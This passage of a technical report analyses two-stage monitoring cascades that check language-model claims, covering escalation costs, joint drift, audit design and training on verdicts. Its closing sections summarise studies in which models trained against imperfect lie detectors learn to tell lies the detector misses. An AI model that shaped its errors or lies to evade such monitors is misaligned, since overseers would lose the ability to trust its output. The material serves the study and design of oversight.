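| Probe using the highest-scoring short window | 9% | 3% | 26% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 6% | 14% | 0.7% |

The linear probe averages over the whole prompt, so a short harmful request among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens has little effect on the score. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily, but it still spreads its weights too widely in a long prompt. Training on long prompts solved this but cost 22 times as much. Scoring windows of ten tokens and keeping the highest score worked nearly as well, without any long training examples.

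Neither method solved the problem of harmful intent that emerged over several turns of a conversation. The training set contained only 41 such conversations, so more data might help.

A detector that scores each claim separately should be less affected by dilution. But a claim late in a conversation may depend on something the user said much earlier, and a detector trained on answers to single questions hasn't been trained to connect the two. Operators should measure recall separately for first answers and for answers late in long conversations, because an average over all traffic could hide the difference.

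### What production figures leave out

TikTok receives hundreds of millions of new videos each day and uses a cascade to moderate them. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Filter-And-Refine*, describe a first stage that compares each new video with a collection of known high-risk ones. It screens out 97.5 percent of traffic without slowing the service. A 7-billion-parameter language model that also processes video judges the remaining 2.5 percent. The researchers report that the cascade uses 1.5 percent of the computing needed to run this model on everything, somewhat less than the model's share of videos would suggest.

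In a live trial on 12 kinds of violation, the system acted on 41 percent more videos and its precision improved by 19 percent. These figures suggest that the system caught more violations, but they don't show how many it missed.

The offline tests don't reveal this either, because all 50,000 test videos came from those the first stage had sent to the second. The tests therefore can't count violations that the first stage missed, and the TikTok researchers acknowledge that it may miss some. Choosing videos this way is still right for testing the second stage. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* warns against using a model's average quality to predict its quality on the selected items it handles in a cascade.

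### When an answer has to wait

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out that a two-stage monitor delays only the small share of inputs that reach its second stage. This is much less true of claim checking, because a long answer has to wait if even one of its claims is escalated. If e is the escalation rate, n is the number of claims and escalations are independent, the share of answers that must wait is

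1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

| Escalation rate per claim | Answers with 5 claims | Answers with 23 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 25% | 73% |
| 13.5% | 52% | 96% |
| 23.5% | 74% | 99.8% |

Suspicious claims tend to cluster, so the real shares would be somewhat lower. Still, an operator who wanted to delay only a tenth of 23-claim answers would have to escalate fewer than 0.5 percent of claims. If 5 percent of claims are false, escalating so few would catch at most 9 percent of the false ones.

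How long users wait depends mainly on the adjudicator. Few users would notice HaluGate's 76 milliseconds, but several rounds of web search can take many seconds. *GMP* (2026), a benchmark for content moderation, notes that frontier models may be too slow and expensive for real-time use, while efficient models can handle most routine traffic.

A probe produces its score while the model is still writing, so the adjudicator can shorten the user's wait by searching before the answer is complete. Suppose an answer takes 20 seconds to write and each search takes 10. Searches for claims flagged in the first half would finish by the time the answer is complete. If the system runs searches in parallel, the user would wait at most 10 more seconds for the rest.

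Another option is to show the answer immediately and add a warning when a verdict arrives, but a user could act on a wrong drug dose before the warning appears.

### When escalations exceed capacity

At an escalation rate of 23.5 percent, a service that handles a million claims a day sends 235,000 of them to its adjudicator, or about 2.7 per second. If each check takes 10 seconds, about 27 checks are running at any moment. Suppose the operator has paid for enough capacity to run 40 checks at once, or four claims per second, and traffic doubles for an hour. By the end of that hour, about 5,200 claims are waiting, and a new one waits about 22 minutes. Clearing the backlog then takes more than an hour.

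Escalations can also surge without a rise in traffic. Kramár and colleagues tested a linear probe with a moving average, the type that did well in Anthropic's 2025 comparison. It wrongly flagged 1 percent of short harmless prompts but 13.6 percent of long ones. An operator with such a detector could see escalations multiply just because users began pasting in whole documents.

When the adjudicator is at capacity, the operator can let claims through unchecked, hold answers back or raise the detector's threshold. Raising the threshold keeps the most suspicious claims in the queue. But if traffic doubled in the million-claim example and capacity stayed the same, the adjudicator could examine fewer than 12 percent of claims, and overall recall would fall from 76.5 percent to below 68 percent. The operator should log every threshold change and keep the skipped claims so that the adjudicator can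 check them when traffic is lower.

### Human review as a third stage

People can review what the adjudicator flags or can't settle, but claim checking produces far more of these cases than misuse monitoring does. At Anthropic's rate of 0.05 percent, a million queries produce 500 flags, which one person could review in about one working day at one minute each. In the million-claim example, the cascade marks 47,750 claims as false. Reviewing them at the same pace would take about 800 hours, or a day's work for 100 people, and a claim that requires reading a source is likely to take longer than a minute.

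Wang, Shi and colleagues describe human moderation as slow, expensive and hard to scale, which is why TikTok automates most of it. A claim checker's operator probably has to reserve human review for cases where a wrong verdict would do serious harm, such as unresolved medical claims or accusations against a named person. Reviewers should also spend some of their time on the audit sample.

Review also takes time, so it rarely suits an answer a user is waiting for. An operator that requires human approval before releasing an answer can offer to deliver it later or withhold the disputed claim in the meantime.

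### Do falling prices make the cascade unnecessary?

If language models become cheap enough, an operator could run the adjudicator on every claim. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

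Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a level of performance, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Estimates also vary with the method. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites work in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another.

In the million-claim example, checking everything with the adjudicator cost about $1.60 for each additional false claim caught. A 13-fold fall over a year would reduce that to about 12 cents, and checking everything would then make sense for many more operators.

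A cheaper adjudicator doesn't reduce the cost of false alarms, however. Used alone, the adjudicator wrongly flags 38,000 more true claims than the cascade does. If each false alarm costs 10 cents in lost trust or wasted time, checking everything still pays off only when a caught error is worth at least about $1, down from about $2.50. Even with a very cheap adjudicator, the detector would be useful as a second opinion.

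Search fees may not fall with model prices either. The cost given earlier for the fact-checking system, 1.3 cents per claim, excludes search fees. If searches add half a cent per claim and stay at that price, a 13-fold fall in the model's price would reduce the total from 1.8 to 0.6 cents, a factor of only three.

Meanwhile, there is more to check. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, and Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use of AI more than doubled. Capacity is only a rough guide to traffic, but if the number of claims also grew 4.6-fold a year, the bill for checking all of them would fall less than threefold.

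Operators may also spend the savings on better adjudicators. Zhu (2026) found in *The Price of Intelligence* that prices adjusted for model quality roughly halved each year, but that the price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models use so many more tokens. Roodman and Bye found a larger fall, partly because they tracked the cheapest way to reach each score, which assumes that buyers keep switching models. An adjudicator that reasons at length and searches repeatedly could easily cost as much per claim next year as it does now.

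If both stages became cheaper at the same rate, the cascade would still save the same percentage. Anthropic's 14-fold cost reduction is about as large as the fall in prices that Roodman and Bye estimate for one year, and an operator can benefit from both. But as total costs fall, the money saved may no longer justify the missed errors, especially in low-volume services where mistakes are expensive.

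A cheaper model with the same benchmark score as the current adjudicator may still do the job worse. Epoch AI's *how persistent is the inference cost burden* cautions that small models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle overall. Before switching, an operator should run both models on the same labelled claims, including some of the unusual ones that the detector tends to escalate.

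## How do the two stages drift together?

An operator needs labels to retrain the detector, and the adjudicator's verdicts are the cheapest ones available. But a detector trained on those verdicts learns to predict them, including the mistaken ones. Joint drift occurs when this kind of feedback makes the two stages' errors more alike over time. Unlike the silent change in a hosted model described earlier, it requires feedback.

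The two stages can drift together when the detector copies the adjudicator's mistakes, when training includes unchecked claims that the system counted as true, or when an operator adjusts the threshold until the stages agree more often.

### Copying the adjudicator's mistakes

Suppose that in the million-claim example, the adjudicator misses false claims only because it can't tell apart two people with the same name. When a claim credits one of them with the other's work, the search finds a page that seems to support it. These mix-ups are 15 percent of the false claims, or 7,500. The adjudicator accepts every mix-up and catches every other false claim it sees, so its recall is still 85 percent.

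The original detector escalates 90 percent of each kind of error. The operator then retrains it on the adjudicator's verdicts, which label every mix-up as true, and the new detector stops escalating mix-ups.

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| False claims escalated | 45,000 | 38,250 |
| True claims escalated | 190,000 | 190,000 |
| Escalated claims the adjudicator marks as false | 20.3% | 20.9% |
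| Total cost | $2,150 | $2,090 |
| Overall recall | 76.5% | 76.5% |
| Overall recall with a perfect adjudicator | 90% | 76.5% |

Agreement has risen slightly and the cost has fallen. Recall hasn't changed, because the adjudicator was already clearing the mix-ups. The damage shows only when the operator tries a better adjudicator. A perfect one would have raised overall recall to 90 percent with the old detector, but it would add nothing with the new one, and the operator could easily conclude that better adjudicators aren't worth the money.

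A real detector might treat mix-ups like ordinary true claims and still escalate a fifth of them. A perfect adjudicator would then reach 79.5 percent.

The same thing can happen with true claims. If the adjudicator regularly rejects one kind of true claim, the detector learns to escalate that kind. In the worst case described earlier, the detector escalates every true claim the adjudicator would reject, and precision falls from 80 to about 45 percent. But the share of escalated claims that the adjudicator marks as false rises from 20 to 36 percent, which looks like an improvement.

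Wrong labels do more harm when they follow a pattern. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a small model to make choices such as which department should handle a customer's message. With 2,818 examples labelled by a language model, it was 86.9 percent accurate. Replacing a fifth of the labels at random lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. Replacing a fifth with the wrong answer the model was already most likely to give lowered it by 7.4 points. Consistent errors do more damage because the model can learn them as a rule, while random errors contradict one another. These results come from single training runs on synthetic data, so the ratio between the two drops is only a rough guide.

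Khan and Misri also found that wrong labels changed the model's confidence. Its average confidence was 6.6 points above its accuracy with the original labels, but 7.2 points below with the consistent errors. A threshold chosen for the old detector may therefore escalate a very different share of claims after retraining.

#### A cascade built to copy

Some cascades deliberately train their cheap models to copy the expensive one. In *Online Cascade Learning for Efficient Inference over Streams*, Nie, Ding and colleagues (2024) first sent every item to a large language model. They trained two smaller models on its answers, which they treated as correct, and the smaller models gradually took over the items they could handle. They trained the rule for when to defer only on items that the large model had answered.

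On a test set of about 3,250 factual claims from FEVER, which the models judged from memory, the best version of the cascade was 78.5 percent accurate, compared with 80.0 percent for GPT-3.5 alone. With a Llama model instead of GPT-3.5, the cascade was slightly more accurate than Llama alone. So copying did no obvious harm to accuracy in a single pass through the claims. But Nie and colleagues didn't report whether the small models made the same mistakes as the large one, and they never replaced the large model with a better one, which is when the harm would appear.

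### Counting unchecked claims as true

The adjudicator gives verdicts only on escalated claims, but retraining the detector also requires examples of claims it should pass. The simplest way to get them is to assign the label "true" to every claim the detector passed. In the million-claim example, more than 99 percent of those labels would be right, but the wrong ones would be on the errors the detector missed, so retraining on these labels teaches it to miss those errors again.

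Another constructed case has 10,000 errors of one type, such as wrong dates for minor events. The detector initially escalates 60 percent of them, and the adjudicator catches 85 percent of those it sees. We assume that each retrained detector escalates the same share of these errors as was labelled false in its training data.

| | Escalated | Caught and labelled false | Labelled true for the next training round |
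|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 6,000 | 5,100 | 4,900 |
| After one retraining | 5,100 | 4,335 | 5,665 |
| After two retrainings | 4,335 | 3,685 | 6,315 |

The share of these errors that the cascade catches falls from 51 to 37 percent. The log contains fewer wrong dates each time, so the operator may think the language model has improved. The operator can't detect the decline from recall calculated on the log either. The detector escalated every false claim in the log, so its recall always appears to be 100 percent.

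The outcome depends heavily on what we assume about retraining. With a perfect adjudicator, the detector would stay at 60 percent. It might improve if it treated all wrong dates as one type, since a 51 percent chance of being false is well above most thresholds for escalation. The detector is more likely to get worse when the errors it misses look different from the ones it catches.

#### Verification bias

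Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. If doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients who tested positive on the first, the first test seems to catch more disease than it does. Begg and Greenes published a standard correction for this in 1983.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates the correction with an imaginary cancer-screening programme for 500 people. Of the 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy, which finds 50 cancers. Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy, which finds 5. Among people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91 percent. But if 5 in 40 people with normal scans have cancer, about 50 of all 400 should have it. Likewise, about 67 of the 100 people with abnormal scans should have cancer. The scan's recall is therefore about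 67 out of 117, or 57 percent.

For a claim checker, the corrected figure is

detector recall = E·f₁ / (E·f₁ + P·f₀)

where E is the number of claims escalated and P the number passed. The share of false claims is f₁ among the escalated claims and f₀ among the passed ones, both estimated from claims that a reliable reference has checked. In the million-claim example, this gives 45,000 / (45,000 + 5,000), or 90 percent.

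The correction assumes that which claims get checked depends only on the detector's result. A random audit meets this assumption, but user complaints don't, because users report only the errors they notice. Checking escalated claims carefully and passed claims with a weaker method doesn't solve the problem. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a guide to sources of bias, warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes a test look too accurate on both.

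#### Selective labels

Machine-learning researchers use the term "selective labels" when earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone gets to see. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) gives the example of bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, the court never learns whether the defendant would have returned for trial. In a commentary on newer methods, *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) explains that the data for judging a new system still often come from the system it is meant to replace.

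The bail study uses differences between judges. Lenient judges release people whom stricter ones would have held, which reveals some of the missing outcomes. An operator can create similar variation by lowering the threshold for a random sample of traffic. This shows what lies just below the usual threshold, but nothing about claims that score below the lowered one.

#### Runaway feedback

Feedback can get much worse when the operator has a fixed budget and spends it where past checks found errors. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) studied software that sends police to the areas where they have recorded the most crime. In their model, an urn holds balls of two colours, one for each of two areas. A ball drawn at random decides which area an officer visits, and each crime found there adds a ball of that area's colour. An area with more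 recorded crime therefore gets more visits, which produce more records.

Ensign and colleagues proved that if officers find crime on 10 percent of visits to one area and 11 percent of visits to another, the second area eventually gets all the visits. If the rates are equal, the long-run split of visits is random and depends on the initial records. Reports from residents reduce the distortion but don't remove it.

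A claim checker could behave this way if the operator divided a fixed number of adjudicator calls between medical and legal claims, for example, according to the errors found in each. If 10 percent of the medical claims and 11 percent of the legal ones were false, all the calls would eventually go to legal claims, but this could take a long time. Ignoring chance, and starting with equal records, legal claims would get only about two thirds of the calls by the time the record of medical errors had grown a thousandfold. A larger difference in error rates would act much faster. A cascade with a fixed threshold and no fixed number of calls avoids this problem, because escalating one claim doesn't displace another.

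### Tuning the threshold for agreement

In the million-claim example, the adjudicator confirms only a fifth of what the detector escalates. An operator may see this as waste and raise the threshold to improve it. With the detector settings used earlier and a 5 percent base rate, this is what would happen:

| Detector recall / false-positive rate | Escalated claims the adjudicator marks as false | Overall recall |
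|---|---|---|
| 96% / 40% | 14% | 81.6% |
| 90% / 20% | 20% | 76.5% |
| 80% / 10% | 29% | 68.0% |

Agreement doubles from the first row to the last, while the share of false claims that get through rises from 18 to 32 percent. Raising the threshold may still be right if adjudicator calls are expensive, but the higher agreement doesn't justify it.

In *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, Akhtyamov (2026) simulated what happens when software makes such adjustments automatically. The task was screening a lender's customers, not checking facts, and it involved no language model. A change in the rules made the old screen flag too many people, and a program searched for better settings. Reviewers checked every flagged case but only 5 percent of the cleared ones.

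The program accepted any change that reduced the errors visible in recent cases, and the easiest way to reduce those errors was to stop flagging people. In 49 of 90 runs, the screen missed more than 10 percent of the people it should have flagged. In one group of runs it missed 80 percent on average, while its false-positive rate looked ideal.

Akhtyamov then required each change to pass a test on past cases, including cleared ones. The change had to reduce the targeted errors by a statistically significant amount and turn no more than 0.5 percent of previously correct decisions into errors. Of 7,449 proposed changes, 144 passed, and none of these increased errors on cases held back for checking. The test was affordable because a program could relabel all the old cases under the new rule. No such rule determines whether a claim is true, so the operator of a claim checker would have to pay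 for the labels.

### Has anyone measured joint drift?

Researchers have measured few cases of this drift in AI pipelines. No published study seems to follow a fact-checking cascade through several rounds of retraining and count the shared errors after each one. Theory and simulation support the mechanisms well, but how much damage they do in real claim checkers is unknown.

The closest production evidence comes from Meta. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes a panel of language-model judges that assessed conversations between businesses' AI agents and their customers. The panel had assisted human reviewers for more than a year before anyone compared it with an independent audit. For failures caused by the agent itself, the panel's recall minus its false-positive rate was −0.022, on a scale where 1 is perfect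 and 0 is no better than chance.

Each part of the panel had looked acceptable when measured separately. Luo and Gao conclude that the process had depended on its human reviewers. The case shows how long a useless score can go unnoticed when nobody checks the whole system. It doesn't prove drift, because there was no earlier audit and the panel may have been poor from the beginning. After repeated audits and revisions, the panel reached 0.55.

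Something closer to joint drift happened later among the human reviewers, whose labels came to match the audit reference on every measure. Luo and Gao treat the reviewers' accuracy from then on as impossible to measure, rather than perfect, because a reference that always matches the labels can't reveal errors in them. They don't explain why the labels and the reference converged.

### How large must an audit be?

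Any remedy needs evidence from outside the loop. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a study of what language-model judges miss, gives similar advice for systems that act on a judge's reports automatically. The most direct way to get such evidence is to audit a random sample of the claims that the detector passed.

In the million-claim example, 5,000 of the 765,000 passed claims are false, or 0.65 percent. To estimate a share p to within a margin m, with 95 percent confidence, the operator needs about

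n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

A margin of 0.2 points requires a sample of about 6,200 claims, of which about 41 should turn out to be false. An estimate of 0.65 percent would then mean that the detector's recall is probably between 87 and 93 percent. As before, it is best to take one claim per answer.

Much smaller audits can be badly misleading. With 400 claims, the operator would expect to find two or three errors. Finding one would lead the operator to estimate recall at 96 percent, and finding five would lead to an estimate of 82 percent. About 7 percent of the time, the operator would find none and estimate 100 percent. Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in simulated screening studies. A study of 5,000 patients in which only a tenth had the definitive test was about as precise as one of 100 patients who all had it.

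An operator can audit fewer claims to detect a rise in errors than to estimate the error rate precisely. In the name mix-up example, retraining raises the share of passed claims that are false from 0.65 to 1.5 percent. An audit of 1,000 passed claims would find about 7 errors before retraining and 15 after. An alarm set at 12 errors would go off about 83 percent of the time after retraining, and about 4 percent of the time if nothing had changed.

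#### Why the adjudicator can't audit itself

Having the adjudicator check the 6,200 audited claims would cost only about $55, but the results would be nearly worthless. The adjudicator would mark about 34 false claims and 308 true ones as false, so about nine in ten of the claims it marked would be true. The next table shows the results it would give in the mix-up example.

| Audit of 6,200 passed claims | Before retraining | After retraining |
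|---|---|---|
| False claims in the sample | 41 | 94 |
| Claims the same adjudicator marks as false | 342 | 339 |

The number of missed errors more than doubles, and the adjudicator's count hardly moves, because it accepts every mix-up.

An independent reference also has to be very accurate. If it marked 1 percent of true claims as false, it would produce 62 false alarms alongside the 41 real errors. Labels from an automated web search are much less accurate than that, so someone should re-examine every claim they mark as false.

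Human review is slow, though. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), a study of tutoring conversations, resolving 29 disputed labels took about 90 minutes, or three minutes each. At that pace, 6,200 claims would take about 320 hours, and finishing in three months would mean reviewing about 70 claims a day. It would be faster to have a model from a different family check the sample first and have people review only the claims it flags. If that model were as accurate as the adjudicator, people would review about 340 claims in 18 hours, but they would never see the errors the model missed.

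*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points to two families of statistical methods that use a small random sample of trusted labels to correct results based on a model's much larger set of labels. These methods remain valid whatever mistakes the model makes, because they rely on how the sample was drawn. How much labour they save depends on how well the model's labels track the trusted ones.

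#### Auditing what the adjudicator cleared

The audit should also cover escalated claims that the adjudicator cleared. In the million-claim example, 6,750 of these 187,250 claims (3.6 percent) are false, more than five times the rate among claims the detector passed. A sample of 500 would contain about 18 false claims, and in the mix-up example all 18 would be mix-ups. An operator who ran this audit before retraining would find the adjudicator's weakness before training the detector on its mistakes.

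#### Searching near known errors

Random audits find few errors per hour of work. A study of the social network Bluesky, *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), instead looked for unlabelled posts that closely resembled known harmful ones. The moderation service had not flagged 289 of the 336 such posts, and neither did its automated classifier when the researchers ran it. Some of these posts may have been harmless, but the researchers examined 36 that had been missed and found that 22 scored just below the classifier's threshold. An operator could search in the same way for claims that resemble confirmed errors. This is a good way to collect training examples, but it can't estimate how many errors get through and is unlikely to find a kind of error that nobody has noticed yet.

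### Reweighting by the chance of being checked

An operator who retrains on audited claims should weight each one by 1 divided by its chance of being checked. The adjudicator checks every escalated claim, so those have a weight of 1. If the operator audits 6,200 of the 765,000 passed claims, each audited claim has a weight of about 123, and the 41 errors found in the audit represent about 5,000 errors among the passed claims. The operator should leave unaudited passed claims out of the training data rather than label them as true.

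In the example with 10,000 wrong dates, auditing one passed claim in a hundred would find about 40 of the 4,000 errors that the detector missed. Giving each of those 40 a weight of 100 would make them represent all 4,000 in the training data. The share of wrong dates labelled false would then rise from 51 to 91 percent. The adjudicator wrongly cleared the remaining 9 percent, and only an audit of its verdicts can correct those errors.

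Ensign and colleagues tested an equivalent method. If police go to an area 90 percent of the time, the system discards 90 percent of the crimes they discover there. In simulations based on data from Oakland, the uncorrected urn model sent every patrol to the busier of two areas. With the correction, the share of patrols sent there approached the right level, about 57 percent.

Reweighting might also have helped in Akhtyamov's simulation. Reviewers there audited 5 percent of cleared cases, so each miss they found represented about twenty, but the simulation counted it as only one error. Counting it twenty times would have balanced the two kinds of error on average, though Akhtyamov didn't test this.

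But large weights magnify mistakes. If the auditor wrongly marks 1 percent of true claims as false, a weight of 123 turns 62 mistakes into 7,600 imaginary errors, more than the 5,000 real ones. And weighting can't account for claims that had no chance of being checked. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the usual adjustments for biased samples often fail with selective labels, even when no hidden factor influenced the decisions. Nie and colleagues' cascade sends some items to the large model at random, which would help, but it does so less often over time. An operator should keep the random share above a fixed minimum.

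### Fixed reference sets

A reference set is a collection of claims with trusted labels that the operator keeps out of training and runs through the checker after every change. Suppose the set contains 500 false claims, 75 of which are name mix-ups. After the retraining in the constructed example, the detector's recall on the set would fall from 90 to 76.5 percent, a drop that is hard to overlook.

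This works only if the operator scores each stage separately, because the whole cascade's recall on the same set would be 76.5 percent before and after. The adjudicator should also judge all 500 claims, including those the detector passes. Its results would show at once that every claim it misses is a mix-up.

If 5 percent of claims are false, you would need to check about 10,000 random claims to find 500 false ones. Planting errors in true statements takes less work, but planted errors may not resemble real ones.

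Reference sets also go out of date. A claim about who runs a company can be true in March and false in June. In another part of his simulation, Akhtyamov tested proposed changes against labels from before the rule change, and the test rejected all of them, including the correct ones. An outdated reference set could block a useful update in the same way.

Luo and Gao describe a system that uses both kinds of set. A fixed set, labelled to match expert judgement, tests each new version of the judge. A second set takes in newly reviewed examples and tests the human reviewers, sometimes without their knowledge. When an operator replaces part of a set, it makes sense to run the current checker on both the old and new versions. Otherwise a change in the claims could look like a change in the checker.

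New items should come partly from random audits. If they come only from cases where the two stages disagreed, the set will never include an error that both stages make.

### Blind review

Reviewers who see a model judge's answer first may go along with it. At Meta, the first reviewer therefore labels each sampled conversation without seeing the judge's answer. If the reviewer and the judge agree, their answer becomes the label. If they disagree, a stronger reviewer decides after seeing both answers and the judge's reasoning. Senior annotators then audit a sample of the decisions.

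This focuses the best reviewers on disputed cases, but an error shared by the judge and the first reviewer becomes an official label unless an audit happens to catch it. At least some of the audit should be blind from start to finish and include cases where everyone agreed, so that it can measure joint drift.

One person's answer is not a reliable reference either. For one agent, Luo and Gao report that human reviewers alone were right about task completion 67.9 percent of the time, compared with 75.6 percent for the judge alone and 82.1 percent for the combined process. For another agent, the human reviewers and the judge were each right 75 percent of the time, and the combined process was right 81.7 percent of the time. Luo and Gao give no confidence intervals. An operator who needs trusted labels should have two people check each claim independently and a third settle their disagreements,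 which at least doubles the labour.

### Using a different model family

A second model is much cheaper than a second person. Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, cites evidence that verification by a model from another family is more useful on average than verification by one from the same family. All of Khan and Misri's data had passed a check before use, in which a model answered each question without seeing the intended label. A labeller from another family still disagreed with 3.5 percent of the test labels, and the trained model's answers differed from the official labels three times as often on those items as on the rest.

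Model families can also err in opposite directions. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across several datasets, Flan-T5 and OPT-IML tended to label too little text as abusive, while LLaMA-2-Chat and GPT-3.5 labelled too much. These models are old, but an operator would have noticed the problem by comparing one from each group, but not by asking the same model twice.

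However, Hossain and colleagues found that frontier models from different companies share almost as many errors as models from the same company, which limits how much a second model family can help. Adding one is a cheap way to find some of the shared errors, but human audits are still needed to estimate how many remain.

The operator can also run the previous version of the detector alongside the new one and collect the claims that the old version would have escalated and the new one passes. If the old version is a probe, this takes almost no extra compute. In the mix-up example, there would be 6,750 such claims, all false. Real differences would be less clear-cut, but a reviewer would probably find errors among these claims much faster than in a random sample. The current adjudicator can't be the reviewer, because it would clear all 6,750 claims in the example.

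## What happens when the checked model is trained on the verdicts?

An operator who has collected thousands of verdicts may also want to use them to train the language model that made the claims. Unlike retraining the detector on the adjudicator's labels, this changes the model, so the detector then has to score text from a model it was not fitted to. Training may reduce the model's errors, but optimising a model against a detector can also teach it to make errors that the detector misses.

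The operator's log may not show whether training reduced the model's errors or made them harder to detect. In the million-claim example, the detector escalates 45,000 false claims and misses 5,000. If it escalates only 4,500 false claims after training, the model may have stopped making the other 40,500 errors, or it may still make them in a form that the detector passes.

| | Before training | Model makes fewer errors | Model's errors evade the detector |
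|---|---|---|---|
| False claims the detector escalates | 45,000 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| False claims the detector misses | 5,000 | 5,000 | 45,500 |
| Detector recall | 90% | 47% | 9% |
| False claims the adjudicator catches | 38,250 | 3,825 | 3,825 |
| Errors in an audit of 1,000 passed claims | 7 | 6 | 56 |

Recall falls even when the model really improves, because training removes the errors the detector is good at catching. A drop in recall therefore doesn't prove evasion. The number of errors an audit finds among passed claims is much better evidence.

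### SOLiD: a cascade that labels training data

The most detailed experiments on this loop concern lies rather than factual errors. Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors) in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They count an answer as a lie only if it contradicts information in the conversation. In one example, the model learns from the prompt that an app recently recommended unsuitable content to children. The company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the lie is that the system has been working normally.

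SOLiD has four steps:

1. Expert labellers mark a small set of answers as truthful or deceptive, and the developer trains a probe on them. The study used 5 percent of its 65,000 examples for this.
2. The probe scores the remaining answers. Answers above the threshold go to a costly labeller who recognises lies. The others go to a cheap labeller who can be fooled, and who usually prefers a convincing lie to an awkward truth.
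3. The developer uses the resulting preferences to train a reward model, which predicts how much labellers will like an answer.
4. The developer trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

Cundy and Gleave simulated the labellers with fixed rewards. A lie that the probe misses earns 2, a truthful answer earns 1, and a lie that the probe catches earns −1. When the labeller compares a lie with a truthful answer to the same question, the probability of preferring the lie is

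e^(lie's reward) / (e^(lie's reward) + e^(truth's reward))

For an undetected lie, this is e² / (e² + e), or about 73 percent. For a detected lie, it is e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e), or about 12 percent. The 2025 paper prints 5 percent for the detected lie, but its formula gives 12 percent.

The procedure doesn't remove the incentive to lie, since the answer with the highest reward is still a lie that gets past the probe. But it can save expert labels when lies are rare. Suppose one in ten of 120,000 answers is a lie. Experts would have to label about 3,000 answers to find 300 lies for training the probe. If the probe then catches 80 percent of lies and wrongly flags 5 percent of truthful answers, it sends another 15,000 answers to the experts. If the experts instead labeled 18,000 answers at random, they would catch only 15 percent of the lies. The average reward for lying would then be 1.55, which is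 higher than the reward for telling the truth. With the probe, the average reward for lying is −0.4.

### What decides between honesty and evasion?

If the probe's recall is r, lies earn an average of

2(1 − r) − r = 2 − 3r

This is less than the reward for the truth when r is above one third. A model that couldn't predict which lies would go undetected should therefore become honest even with a poor probe. In the experiments, honesty required a much better probe.

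Cundy and Gleave first used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question and learns from their relative scores. When the probe's recall was below roughly 70 percent, the trained models lied in more than 85 percent of their answers. A model trained using a probe with 57 percent recall lied in 93 percent of its test answers, compared with 8 percent for a model trained using a probe with 95 percent recall.

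High recall lowers the average reward for lying and leaves the reward model with few examples of successful lies to learn from. The second effect is weaker when the reward model needs fewer examples to learn. When Cundy and Gleave trained a reward model on the exact rewards instead of noisy preferences, the probe needed about 15 points more recall before the language model became honest.

The limit on how far the model may change also matters. GRPO maximises

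reward − β × KL divergence

where the KL divergence measures how far the model's outputs have moved from those of a reference model, and β sets the penalty for moving. With a recall of about 70 percent and a β below 0.05, about 90 percent of answers were undetected lies. As β increased, deception fell towards zero. With a recall of about 90 percent, β made much less difference. A strong limit works because the reference model is mostly honest. It would be less useful for a model that already hallucinates often, since it would also hold the model close to its old errors.

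The third factor is how much the model can explore during training. Cundy and Gleave also used DPO, which trains on a fixed set of answer pairs, so it never scores new answers from the model. At realistic levels of recall, fewer than 25 percent of the resulting model's answers were lies. But methods like DPO usually produce less capable models than methods that let the model generate answers during training.

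A claim checker could easily fall short of these conditions. SOLiD's costly labeller never makes a mistake, so the whole system's recall equals the probe's. In the million-claim example, overall recall is 76.5 percent, only slightly above the level at which GRPO produced deceptive models. On long answers, Obeso and colleagues' plain probe had recall below that level at a 10 percent false-positive rate, even before any adjudicator errors. Cundy and Gleave recommend recall above 90 percent. The threshold will differ for factual errors, and nobody seems to have measured it, but these numbers are a reason not to train on a cascade's verdicts just because they are available.

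Patterns in the adjudicator's mistakes also affect training. In the earlier name mix-up example, the mix-ups would receive the same reward as true claims.

### Does the procedure work for larger models?

A larger model could make SOLiD safer, because its activations may reveal lies more clearly. It could also make SOLiD more dangerous, because a larger reward model may be better at recognising which lies succeed. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, using Llama models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models up to 32 billion. They adjusted the penalty during training so that every model moved about equally far from its reference model.

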